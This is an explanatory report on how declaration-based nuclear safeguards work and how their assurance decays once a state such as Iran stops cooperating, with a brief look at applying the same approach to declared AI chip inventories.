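# How verification based on declared inventories holds up when a participant stops cooperating: nuclear safeguards and AI compute

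## Background: regimes that start from what participants declare

Many arms control agreements start from a list in which each participant declares its holdings of some controlled item, and an outside body checks the list. Nuclear safeguards are the largest working example, and Iran is a clear case of the checks stopping. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kg. Its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the inspectors left, and Iran has kept them out of its enrichment plants ever since. A year later the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) still gave the figure for 13 June 2025 and said that the agency had no information on the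 stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. In November 2026 a restricted IAEA document, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, again gave 440.9 kg.

### The treaty bargain and its inspectorate

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, divides its parties into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

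The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) sets out the exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty article by article. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept safeguards that verify this (Article III). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help anyone else build them (Article I). All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to trade in the technology (Article IV), and all promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). Article III also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. A state that wants to buy fuel and reactors therefore has a commercial reason to declare what it has.

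The IAEA's 1956 Statute predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gives the agency two jobs, to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to make sure that the agency's help does not serve military ends. Early safeguards covered particular facilities or shipments, so a country importing a reactor accepted inspection of that reactor and perhaps of nothing else. According to an IAEA paper for its General Conference, the treaty shifted the emphasis to a state's whole fuel cycle. The older arrangement survives in India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. The agency inspects, evaluates and reports, but it cannot itself compel a state to comply. Enforcement falls to the UN Security Council and individual governments, as Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*.

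### Three kinds of agreement

The treaty obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. These agreements follow the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere else. The safeguards do not cover mining or ore processing, however, and the full procedures apply only once material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency.

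Nearly all parties to the treaty have a comprehensive agreement in force. In 2025, 182 states had one and three parties still lacked one, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report on the IAEA's results for that year. Two of the three, Guinea and Somalia, have since brought theirs into force, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). States with little or no nuclear material can add a *small quantities protocol*, which reduces their obligations. Under the protocol's original wording, a state does not even have to file an initial report on its material, and the IAEA declines to draw any conclusion about states that still use that wording.

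The *Additional Protocol*, whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, requires a participating state to report more of its nuclear-related activity and update those declarations. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the declared facilities. States can decline the protocol, and of the 182 with comprehensive agreements, 138 had a protocol in force in 2025.

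The five nuclear-weapon states have *voluntary offer agreements*. Each state offers a list of facilities, the IAEA applies safeguards at the ones it selects, and the state may later withdraw material. El Balad reports that, for 2025, the IAEA found that material under safeguards at the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements permit. This finding gives no assurance about how much nuclear material any of the five states possesses.

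### One ordinary year

In a state that cooperates, nuclear safeguards begin with bookkeeping. The operator of each facility records how much nuclear material arrives, leaves, is produced and is lost in processing. Periodically, the operator also counts and measures all the material on site and lists each item's type, quantity, form and location. A national authority collects these records and sends accounting reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

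The state supplies *design information* along with its accounts. This describes the features of a facility that inspectors need to know to safeguard it. The original rule required it about 180 days before a new plant first received nuclear material. The current rule requires it as soon as the state decides to build, which gives the agency years to plan its measurements and to notice if the building differs from the drawings.

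Inspectors then visit the sites to compare the books with the reports, take their own measurements and samples, and check the seals and cameras that monitor material between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports figures for 2025 from an IAEA video: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The model agreement concentrates this effort on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material that could readily be made into a weapon.

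Back in Vienna, analysts put the pieces together. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what the agency gathers through its own safeguards work, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The analysts test each stream against the others and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. For the United Arab Emirates, which runs a nuclear power station, the cycle for 2025 ended in the best available result for the fourth year running, as reported in Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*

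That best result is called the "broader conclusion". Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) defines it as the agency finding no sign of diversion of declared material, misuse of declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities. Most states receive a lesser result. Figures from El Balad and the European Union divide the 182 states with comprehensive agreements as follows.

| Situation in 2025 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
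|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| No Additional Protocol in force | 32 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Small quantities protocol with the original text | 11 | Nothing |
| Iran | 1 | Nothing about material previously declared at several facilities |

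### Why the owner writes the list

Safeguards start from the state's own declaration, even though the state is the party under suspicion, partly because of sovereignty. States accepted safeguards on condition that the intrusion had limits, and those limits appear throughout the 1972 model agreement. The agency must avoid undue interference in the running of facilities, may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect industrial secrets, and must obtain the state's consent to each inspector it designates. Few states would have accepted an inspectorate with the right to search the country and compile its own inventory.

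Starting from declarations also saves labour, because checking a sample of a participant's entries takes far less work than measuring everything from scratch. Under the model safeguards agreement, the agency must make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid duplicating it.

The owner also knows more than an outsider. A plant operator has weighed every cylinder that arrived and knows how much material usually sticks to the pipes. An outsider could reconstruct some of this, but slowly and with larger errors.

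A declaration also commits the state to a specific claim. If inspectors later find an enrichment hall that the state did not declare, the omission is already a breach, and they do not have to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb.

All this works only if the declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it lists is true, and *complete*, meaning that nothing that belongs on it is missing. Suppose a state declares two stores with 50 canisters in each. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting both stores, counting the canisters and measuring the contents of some. But they will learn very little about whether a third store exists, however carefully they do this. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as satellite images, trade records, traces of uranium in dust, or a mismatch between the ore the state bought and the fuel it reports.

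Completeness matters because a government that wants a secret weapon can leave all its declared material in place and run an undeclared program alongside it. Iraq did so before 1991 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Lawyers have argued over whether a comprehensive agreement by itself entitles the IAEA to look for undeclared material. Since the early 1990s the agency has acted on the view that it does, and in a booklet on its strengthened system it calls for credible assurance about both declared and undeclared material. Even so, the agency will not vouch for the absence of undeclared activity without the wider access of an Additional Protocol. The table shows that for 95 of the 182 states, a little over half, the IAEA vouched for the declared inventory but not for its completeness.

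### Robustness, and why it differs from catching cheats

Under the model agreement, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Both aims presuppose a participant that keeps admitting inspectors while it cheats. Such a participant has to hide the diversion while keeping up routine cooperation, and the inspectors' job is to find the discrepancy between what it declares and what it holds.

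A participant that openly stops cooperating poses a different problem. The refusal is obvious the same day, but it is then hard to establish what the inventory contains. Here, *robustness* means the assurance that remains once cooperation ends.

A regime can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Before June 2025 the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times. Anyone who removed a cylinder of highly enriched uranium from a declared store would have run a serious risk of discovery within days. But nearly all of this ability to detect removals depended on people and instruments that were there with Iran's permission, and it was lost when Iran withdrew that permission. The 1972 SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They limited large fixed objects such as missile silos,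 which each side counted with its own satellites. Satellite counts can continue during a dispute because they don't require the other side's permission, but satellites are poor at detecting what is inside a closed building.

Robustness therefore depends a good deal on where the assurance came from and whether that source needs the participant's permission. It also depends on what was declared, since a power reactor will be in the same place next year, whereas a few hundred kilograms of uranium in cylinders can be moved by road overnight. Robustness also changes with time. The figure of 440.9 kg is still good evidence about 13 June 2025, but it is weaker evidence about every later date. How fast it weakens depends on the question. The location of the material may be out of date within hours, while the total can grow only as fast as working centrifuges allow.

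### AI compute as something to declare

Some proposals would apply the same method to the hardware behind artificial intelligence. An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and a data centre is a building that supplies thousands of these chips with power, cooling and fast connections so that they can work together on one task. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, is the total number of FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, so that a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. Wasil reports proposals for an international body that would monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. The comparison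 is attractive because chips are separate objects that an inspector can count, and they sell for up to tens of thousands of dollars apiece, so their owners have reason to keep track of them. A few firms design most of the chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so production records might serve as a check on what buyers declare. Krawec matches the itemised inventory of a nuclear facility with a "Hardware Inventory Report" for a data centre, but rates its present feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one.

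## How inspectors check a declared inventory

Inspectors first check whether the figures in a declaration add up, as they would with a set of accounts, and then whether the material on the site matches them. The IAEA developed other methods for undeclared sites after its experience in Iraq.

### The material balance

The basic unit of the accounts is the *material balance area*, which may be a whole facility or part of one, such as a powder store. Its boundary must be drawn so that the operator can measure everything that crosses it and, when necessary, everything inside. The state's first report to the IAEA gives the opening stock. The state then reports every receipt, shipment or other change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened.

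The operator usually takes stock once a year, after staff have cleaned out the equipment as far as they can. The state sends the result to the IAEA as a *physical inventory listing*, which describes each batch separately. Inspectors arrive during the count or soon after it, so they can compare the list with the material before much of it moves.

The two counts at either end of the period, and the recorded changes between them, give the balance:

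MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added (receipts and production), Y is everything removed (shipments, measured waste and known losses) and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the *book inventory*, the amount that should be there. MUF, or *material unaccounted for*, is the amount by which PE falls short of the book inventory.

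Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 20,000 kg of uranium, receives 300,000 kg and ships 295,000 kg. The book inventory is 25,000 kg. If the operator finds only 24,600 kg, the material unaccounted for is 400 kg.

Whether 400 kg matters depends partly on what somebody could make from it. The IAEA measures this in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, the IAEA sets it at 8 kg. For uranium, it counts only the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, meaning at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kg if it is below 20 per cent, because the material needs further enrichment first. If the factory's uranium were enriched to 4 per cent, the missing 400 kg would contain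 16 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

### Why the remainder is rarely zero

Reactor fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so operators account for it by counting. The material unaccounted for should be exactly zero, and any other figure means someone made a mistake or an assembly is missing.

Plants that handle gas, powder or liquid can't work this way. Every figure in their balance is measured, with errors from the scales, the sampling and the chemical analysis. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters. Operators estimate this *hold-up* from models of the equipment, which is less certain than an ordinary weighing, and may not recover some of it until they dismantle the plant. An honest plant will therefore show a small loss in some years and a small gain in others. A remainder of zero every year would be suspicious, because an operator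 can bring the balance to any figure it likes by overstating the waste it has thrown away.

Statisticians combine all these errors into one standard deviation for the balance, written σ. The IAEA compares a plant's σ with reference values, which are based on operating experience in the 1970s and express the error as a share of the material in the balance. The last column of the table divides the significant quantity by this expected error to give the amount of material at which σ equals one significant quantity, assuming the uranium is low-enriched.

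| Type of plant or store | Expected error (σ) | Amount at which σ equals one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 37,500 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 25,000 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1,600 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 800 kg of plutonium |
| Scrap store | 4% | 200 kg of plutonium |
| Waste store | 25% | 32 kg of plutonium |

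For the fuel factory, 0.3 per cent of 300,000 kg is 900 kg, so a shortfall of 400 kg is well within ordinary error.

Analysts assume that nothing is missing and raise an alarm only if the remainder's distance from zero exceeds a threshold, traditionally two or three standard deviations. A lower threshold catches more diversions but also causes more false alarms, each of which sends inspectors to investigate a state that has done nothing wrong. The IAEA generally keeps the false alarm rate very low, for example at 1 per cent.

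A large reprocessing plant could lose a lot of plutonium without setting off an alarm. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium from it, and a large commercial one is built to separate about 8,000 kg a year. At that scale, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the alarm goes off when the measured shortfall exceeds about 186 kg. Removing 8 kg over the year raises the chance of an alarm from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss would have to reach about 290 kg, or 36 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, the annual balance gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity only at plants that separate less than about 220 kg a year.

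Better instruments and smaller balance areas shrink these numbers, but the problem grows in proportion to the plant. One remedy is to close the balance more often. In *near real time accountancy* the operator keeps running data on every item and gives the IAEA access to them with little delay. If the plant in the example closed its balance every month and measured each month's material to 1 per cent, σ would fall to about 7 kg, and an 8 kg removal within one month would have roughly a 13 per cent chance of raising the alarm. That chance is ten times better than before, but still poor. Twelve tests a year also give twelve chances of a false alarm, and a diverter can take a little each month. Repeated tests do not correct for a badly calibrated scale, which will be wrong in the same direction every time. Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely heavily on seals, cameras and their own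 presence.

### Sampling against false records

The diverter in the reprocessing example kept honest books and hid the loss in the measurement error. A bolder diverter can falsify the books. The operator empties some containers, goes on recording them as full, and the balance comes out perfectly. According to the IAEA, the only way to detect this is to measure the containers concerned and compare the result with the operator's figure. Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they take a random sample, whose size comes from this formula:

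n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

N is the number of containers in a group of similar ones. β is the chance of missing the diversion that inspectors will accept. d is the smallest number of containers a diverter would have to empty to get the amount of concern. Inspectors calculate d by dividing that amount by the average content of a container and rounding up. The result, n, is the number of containers to check, also rounded up.

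If inspectors check n out of N containers, the chance that they miss one particular empty container is 1 − n/N. The chance that they miss all d empty containers is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

For example, a store might have 100 containers, each recorded as holding 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A diverter who wants one significant quantity, 25 kg, has to empty five of them, so d is 5. If the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, β is 0.1. The fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.631, and 100 × (1 − 0.631) is 36.9, so they must check 37 containers. This formula is an approximation. An exact calculation gives a 90.7 per cent chance of detection when 37 are checked.

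The number of containers inspectors must check depends heavily on how concentrated the material is. If each container held 25 kg, a diverter would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 90 out of 100. With 1 kg in each, the diverter would have to empty 25, and a sample of nine would be enough. A bigger store also needs a bigger sample. With 1,000 containers of 5 kg, the sample rises to 370 because five empty containers are much harder to find among so many. An opinion poll can represent a whole country with a thousand respondents because it estimates an average, whereas an inspector is looking for a few particular containers.

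The IAEA usually aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection, which in the first store means sampling 5, 13 or 37 items. Even a low chance may deter a state that has a lot to lose from being caught.

The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a falsified container will recognise it. An empty container is easy to recognise, but the diverter could instead take 5 per cent from each of the 100 containers, which also adds up to 25 kg. Every container the inspectors choose would then be short, and they would notice only if their instruments could reliably measure a 5 per cent shortfall. Inspectors therefore do quick checks on many of the sampled containers and slow, precise measurements on a few.

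A diverter might also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, so that the IAEA counts it twice. Inspectors can respond by visiting both plants at once. At some fuel factories, the operator sends its daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. Because the operator has already submitted its figures by then, it cannot adjust them to suit the visit.

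### How often to look

A yearly count would be of little use if a state could build a bomb in a month. The IAEA therefore sets *timeliness goals* for how soon its inspectors should be able to detect the loss of a significant quantity. It bases these goals on estimates of *conversion time*, the time needed to turn diverted material into the metal components of a bomb. The figures below combine the conversion times with the goals from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

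| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA still uses the one-month goal. According to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency reminded Iran of the goal in late July 2025, when a check of the declared highly enriched uranium was already overdue.

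The conversion times assume that the state has already built all the necessary plants, tested them with dummy material, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. A state that has done none of this will need much longer. The estimates also leave out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

Even so, the goals are fairly lenient for the most dangerous material. On the IAEA's own assumptions, a state that took highly enriched metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the next one. The goals also cover only detection and leave no time to react. The one-month figure can be defended only on the grounds that few states are nearly that well prepared, and that weekly visits to every such store would be more expensive or intrusive than governments will accept. The first of these grounds depends on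 a judgement about what a state has not declared. The IAEA recognises this, and allows longer intervals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

### What Iraq left off the list

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights to search the country. Inspectors then found a large secret programme to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

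The balance and the sampling could not have revealed a programme missing from the declared inventory. The access rules limited inspectors further, since routine inspections reach only the *strategic points* that the IAEA and the state have agreed in advance. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason, and it had to consult the state first and obtain its agreement to the wider access.

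*Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) dates the most significant changes in the safeguards system to the years after 1991 and describes them as a change in the philosophy of verification. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme that divided its proposals into those inspectors could adopt at once under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

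The protocol also requires a state to declare its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, the factories that make specialised equipment, its exports of that equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Much of this contains no nuclear material, but a secret programme needs people, parts and ore, so a fuller picture of the legitimate industry gives analysts more places where they might find signs of a secret programme.

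Inspectors can follow up with complementary access, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site for another purpose. They may not use it to check the whole declaration systematically. At most locations away from nuclear sites, they may use it only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. A state may ask for *managed access*, under which it might, for example, cover commercially sensitive equipment, provided that inspectors can still settle what they came to check.

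### Dust, newspapers and the state as a whole

Environmental sampling was one of the measures the IAEA could introduce without the protocol, at places where inspectors already had access. An inspector wipes a surface with a piece of very clean cotton, and a laboratory tests it for traces of uranium and plutonium. The main risk is contamination, so inspectors work in pairs, with only one person touching the cloth. They may first swipe their own hands and clothing to check for particles carried from the last plant they visited.

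The laboratory can dissolve the whole swipe and measure its average composition, or pick out individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure each one. Measuring particles often reveals more, because the average can hide a few specks of highly enriched uranium among a great deal of natural uranium dust. A state that declares enrichment only up to 5 per cent would have to explain those specks. There may be an innocent explanation, such as second-hand equipment that arrived contaminated, and a speck reveals little about how much material it came from. Swipes are therefore most useful for showing inspectors what to investigate with the other methods.

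The protocol also provides for sampling air, water and soil over a wide area, which in principle could point to a plant that nobody has named. But the IAEA may not ask for this until its Board of Governors has approved the technique and procedures and the agency has consulted the state.

The agency also gathers evidence from its offices. According to Krawec, a database called the Open Source Information System searches the web twice a day for terms connected with the nuclear fuel cycle and collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks its likely relevance, and an analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this. Other governments also send tips, including reports of exports they have refused to license.

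The IAEA also checks each state's accounts against those of its trading partners. When one state reports shipping nuclear material to another, the IAEA looks for the matching receipt. It writes to governments every quarter about imports that do not match, and ignores only differences below about 0.002 of a significant quantity. A state that wants to hide an import of declared material therefore needs the exporter to hide it as well.

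Each year, analysts combine all this with the state's reports and the inspectors' results to evaluate the state as a whole. They map the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity. One route might start with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and end in a hidden workshop that makes plutonium metal. Analysts plan inspections to cover the steps on each route. They deliberately leave out of this analysis any judgement about whether the government wants a bomb.

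This approach, called the *State-level concept*, has been contentious. *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021), from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, traces a heated dispute in 2012, when some member states objected to the concept and to how the agency had explained it. The dispute was still going on in 2021. The difficulty is that two states with the same kind of plant and the same material could expect much the same inspections under the older criteria, but may not under the newer approach. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Director General replied that the concept creates no new rights or obligations for either side. The agency also limits itself to six factual criteria when it tailors its plans, including the state's technical capabilities, the type of agreement it has signed and how well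 it cooperates.

### Which steps need the participant's consent

Legally, a state gives most of its consent once, when it signs the agreement, and a later refusal may be a breach. But inspectors cannot force their way in, so in practice they need the state's cooperation at every visit. The table shows what each check requires from the state.

| Check | What the state has to do | Can the IAEA do it alone? |
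|---|---|---|
| Inventory listings and material balances | Measure the material and send reports | No |
| Sampling and measuring containers | Admit inspectors to the store | No |
| Reading seals and cameras | Leave them in place and allow access or data transmission | No |
| Environmental swipes | Admit inspectors to the building | No |
| Complementary access | Apply the Additional Protocol and open the location | No |
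| Matching imports with exports | Report its own side of each transfer | In part, from the trading partner's reports |
| Open-source analysis and satellite images | Nothing | Yes |
| Information from other governments | Nothing | Yes |

Checks that don't require a state's consent are weakest at establishing what accountancy is best at establishing, such as how much material a store contains. According to the IAEA, the state's reports and the agency's safeguards work supply the great majority of the information it uses. A state that stops reporting and refuses access to inspectors cuts off all of the information from its reports and most of the information from safeguards work.

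## Continuity of knowledge and how it is lost

An inspector's measurement of a container of uranium is of little use a month later unless the inspector knows that nobody has opened the container since. *Continuity of knowledge* is the unbroken record, from seals, cameras and visits, that lets inspectors keep relying on an old measurement. Bean, Blair and Pickett (2014) add in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions with Confidence* that the data must be authentic, and complete enough to support a definite conclusion that nobody is diverting nuclear material.

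An inventory check establishes how much material a store holds at one moment, and continuity of knowledge confirms that this amount has not changed since. It cannot replace the measurement, because an intact seal on a container that nobody has measured shows only that the contents have stayed inside. But it greatly reduces the need to measure again, which matters because the IAEA has about 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover.

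### How seals and cameras work

A safeguards seal closes a loop of metal wire or optical fibre threaded through a lid or door. It does not keep anyone out, but opening the lid or door leaves evidence. Inspectors have to examine the seal, the loop and the container itself, because someone could leave the seal alone and cut through the back.

Passive seals have no electronics. Each has a unique number and markings, which inspectors compare with their records. A broken passive seal shows that somebody opened the container since the last visit. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors the loop and logs every opening and closing, so inspectors also learn when somebody opened it.

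Cameras cover areas where people have to work and a seal would be in the way. Inspectors compare the footage with the operator's declarations, for example by counting the fuel elements that a crane loads. Other instruments, such as radiation detectors that register nuclear material passing through a doorway, take measurements unattended. Tamper-indicating equipment and digital authentication help inspectors establish that a recording came from the right instrument and that nobody has altered it. Some instruments transmit their data to the IAEA if the state agrees, while others store it on site.

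How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a diversion could happen. Bean and colleagues borrow a rule from signal processing and suggest checking at least twice in the time a diversion would take. If a state needed twelve months to divert and further enrich fresh reactor fuel, inspectors would check the fuel at least every six months.

### What a gap does, and what remeasurement can repair

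Staff may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, and a camera may stop because the power failed, so neither event proves theft. After either one, though, inspectors can no longer assume that the earlier measurement still holds, so the IAEA verifies the material again.

Bean and colleagues describe continuity of knowledge as a level of confidence that is highest just after a measurement, falls slowly over time and rises again with each check. A failed device causes a sudden drop, and below some threshold a full re-verification is needed. For a single method, they multiply factors such as elapsed time, equipment failure and possible tampering, so a zero for any factor makes the product zero. Where several methods cover the same item, they take a weighted average, which they admit is a simplification. The average undervalues backups. If a seal and a camera each had a 90 per cent chance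 of revealing an opening, and failed independently, at least one would reveal it 99 per cent of the time, but the average would still be 90 per cent.

Remeasurement can close a gap in monitoring only if inspectors have an earlier total to compare the result with. Suppose a camera fails for a month in a store of 100 measured cylinders. If inspectors then find the same 100 cylinders with the same contents, they know that nothing is missing, although somebody may have taken a cylinder out and brought it back. If the camera instead fails in a workshop that makes machine parts, inspectors can count every part the owner shows them, but they have no independent figure for how many the workshop made that month. The owner's records may help, but the owner could have falsified them.

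### A simple model of growing uncertainty

Once monitoring stops, the most that a state could have is:

upper bound = S<sub>0</sub> + P × t

S<sub>0</sub> is the last verified stock, P is the most the state's plants can produce in a month, and t is the number of months since the last check. The lower bound for any one place falls to zero as soon as somebody could have moved the items, but the lower bound for the whole country falls only if the state could have used up, diluted, exported or lost some of its stock.

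If a store held 400 kg when inspectors left, and the country's plants can make 10 kg a month, the country could have up to 460 kg six months later. The store could contain all of it or none of it, and could have been emptied within a day of the inspectors' departure.

P has to be production capacity, because recent output can be a poor guide to future output. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) put Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium gas at 182.3 kg in late October 2024 and its average output at about 7.6 kg a month. Had inspectors lost access then, they would have expected about 240 kg by mid-June 2025 at that rate. The IAEA's figure for mid-June was 440.9 kg, because the stock had grown more than four times as fast. The extra 200 kg contained about 120 kg of uranium-235, nearly five significant quantities. Some spare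 capacity was already visible in October, when about two-fifths of Iran's installed enrichment capacity was not enriching uranium.

Assuming a constant rate is also too simple for some questions. Albright and colleagues calculated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for almost ten bombs in the first month, about three more in the second and roughly one a month after that. Output would be highest in the first month because Iran could start with uranium it had already enriched most of the way.

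### Amount, place and form

Losing track of a stockpile can mean not knowing how much exists, where it is or what form it is in, and these are separate unknowns. Information about the location can go out of date long before information about the amount does. Form covers both the enrichment level and the chemical state, such as gas, oxide or metal, and changing it takes time and suitable equipment.

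A stock of enriched uranium can become more dangerous even as its total falls. According to the November issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Iran's total enriched uranium fell by 267.2 kg between August and October 2022, while the part enriched up to 20 per cent grew by 54.5 kg and the part enriched up to 60 per cent by 6.7 kg. The total fell because Iran was feeding its least enriched uranium back into the centrifuges.

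Knowing the amount, location or form of the uranium does not reveal the other two. An exact total does little to help inspectors find the cylinders, and a satellite image of a sealed tunnel entrance cannot show whether the uranium behind it is still gas.

### Iran from February 2021 to June 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let the IAEA monitor more than a comprehensive safeguards agreement allows. Inspectors followed the production of rotors and bellows for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. Rotors are the thin tubes that spin, and bellows are the flexible joints in some rotors. Inspectors also monitored uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, and heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural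 uranium.

The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments in 2019. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped the remaining monitoring under the deal. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA no longer received updated declarations under the protocol and could no longer make complementary access visits. Iran also dropped the rule on early design information, although the IAEA maintains that a state cannot do this on its own.

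The cameras kept running for more than a year. Under a temporary understanding, inspectors serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seal, and nobody at the agency could watch them. If Iran had returned to the deal, inspectors could have compared its declarations with the recordings and filled in most of the missing period.

In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data, leaving a gap in that record. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) dates the gap from June 2021 to January 2022 and doubts that the IAEA could ever establish whether Iran diverted centrifuge parts during that time.

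In June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove monitoring equipment that its safeguards agreement did not require. Inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at the Natanz plant and a flow meter at the heavy water plant. About 40 cameras used for ordinary safeguards were not affected, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The Director General estimated in the June issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment went back within three to four weeks, but it did not.

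By November the IAEA was saying that recovery would be much harder. Iran would have to hand over the recordings and all related records, and inspectors would have to compare these with each other and use wider access to check them. Even then, they would struggle to confirm the inventories for the months without cameras. The agency could eventually set a new baseline, but it could not rule out that activity during the gap had been very different from what it had seen before. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA declared two years later, in its November 2024 report, that it had lost continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate and could not restore it. The IAEA (2025) repeated this finding on 31 May 2025, two weeks before the first air strikes.

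Inspectors kept much better track of enriched uranium over the same four years. They could no longer demand daily access to the enrichment plants, but they still went in regularly. They measured the enriched gas once operators had withdrawn it from the centrifuges, estimated what was still inside the equipment, and could check each plant's full inventory once a year. In October 2022, for instance, the agency estimated that Iran had 62.3 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent in gas form. Two days after the date of that estimate, inspectors verified 53 kg of such material in a single store.

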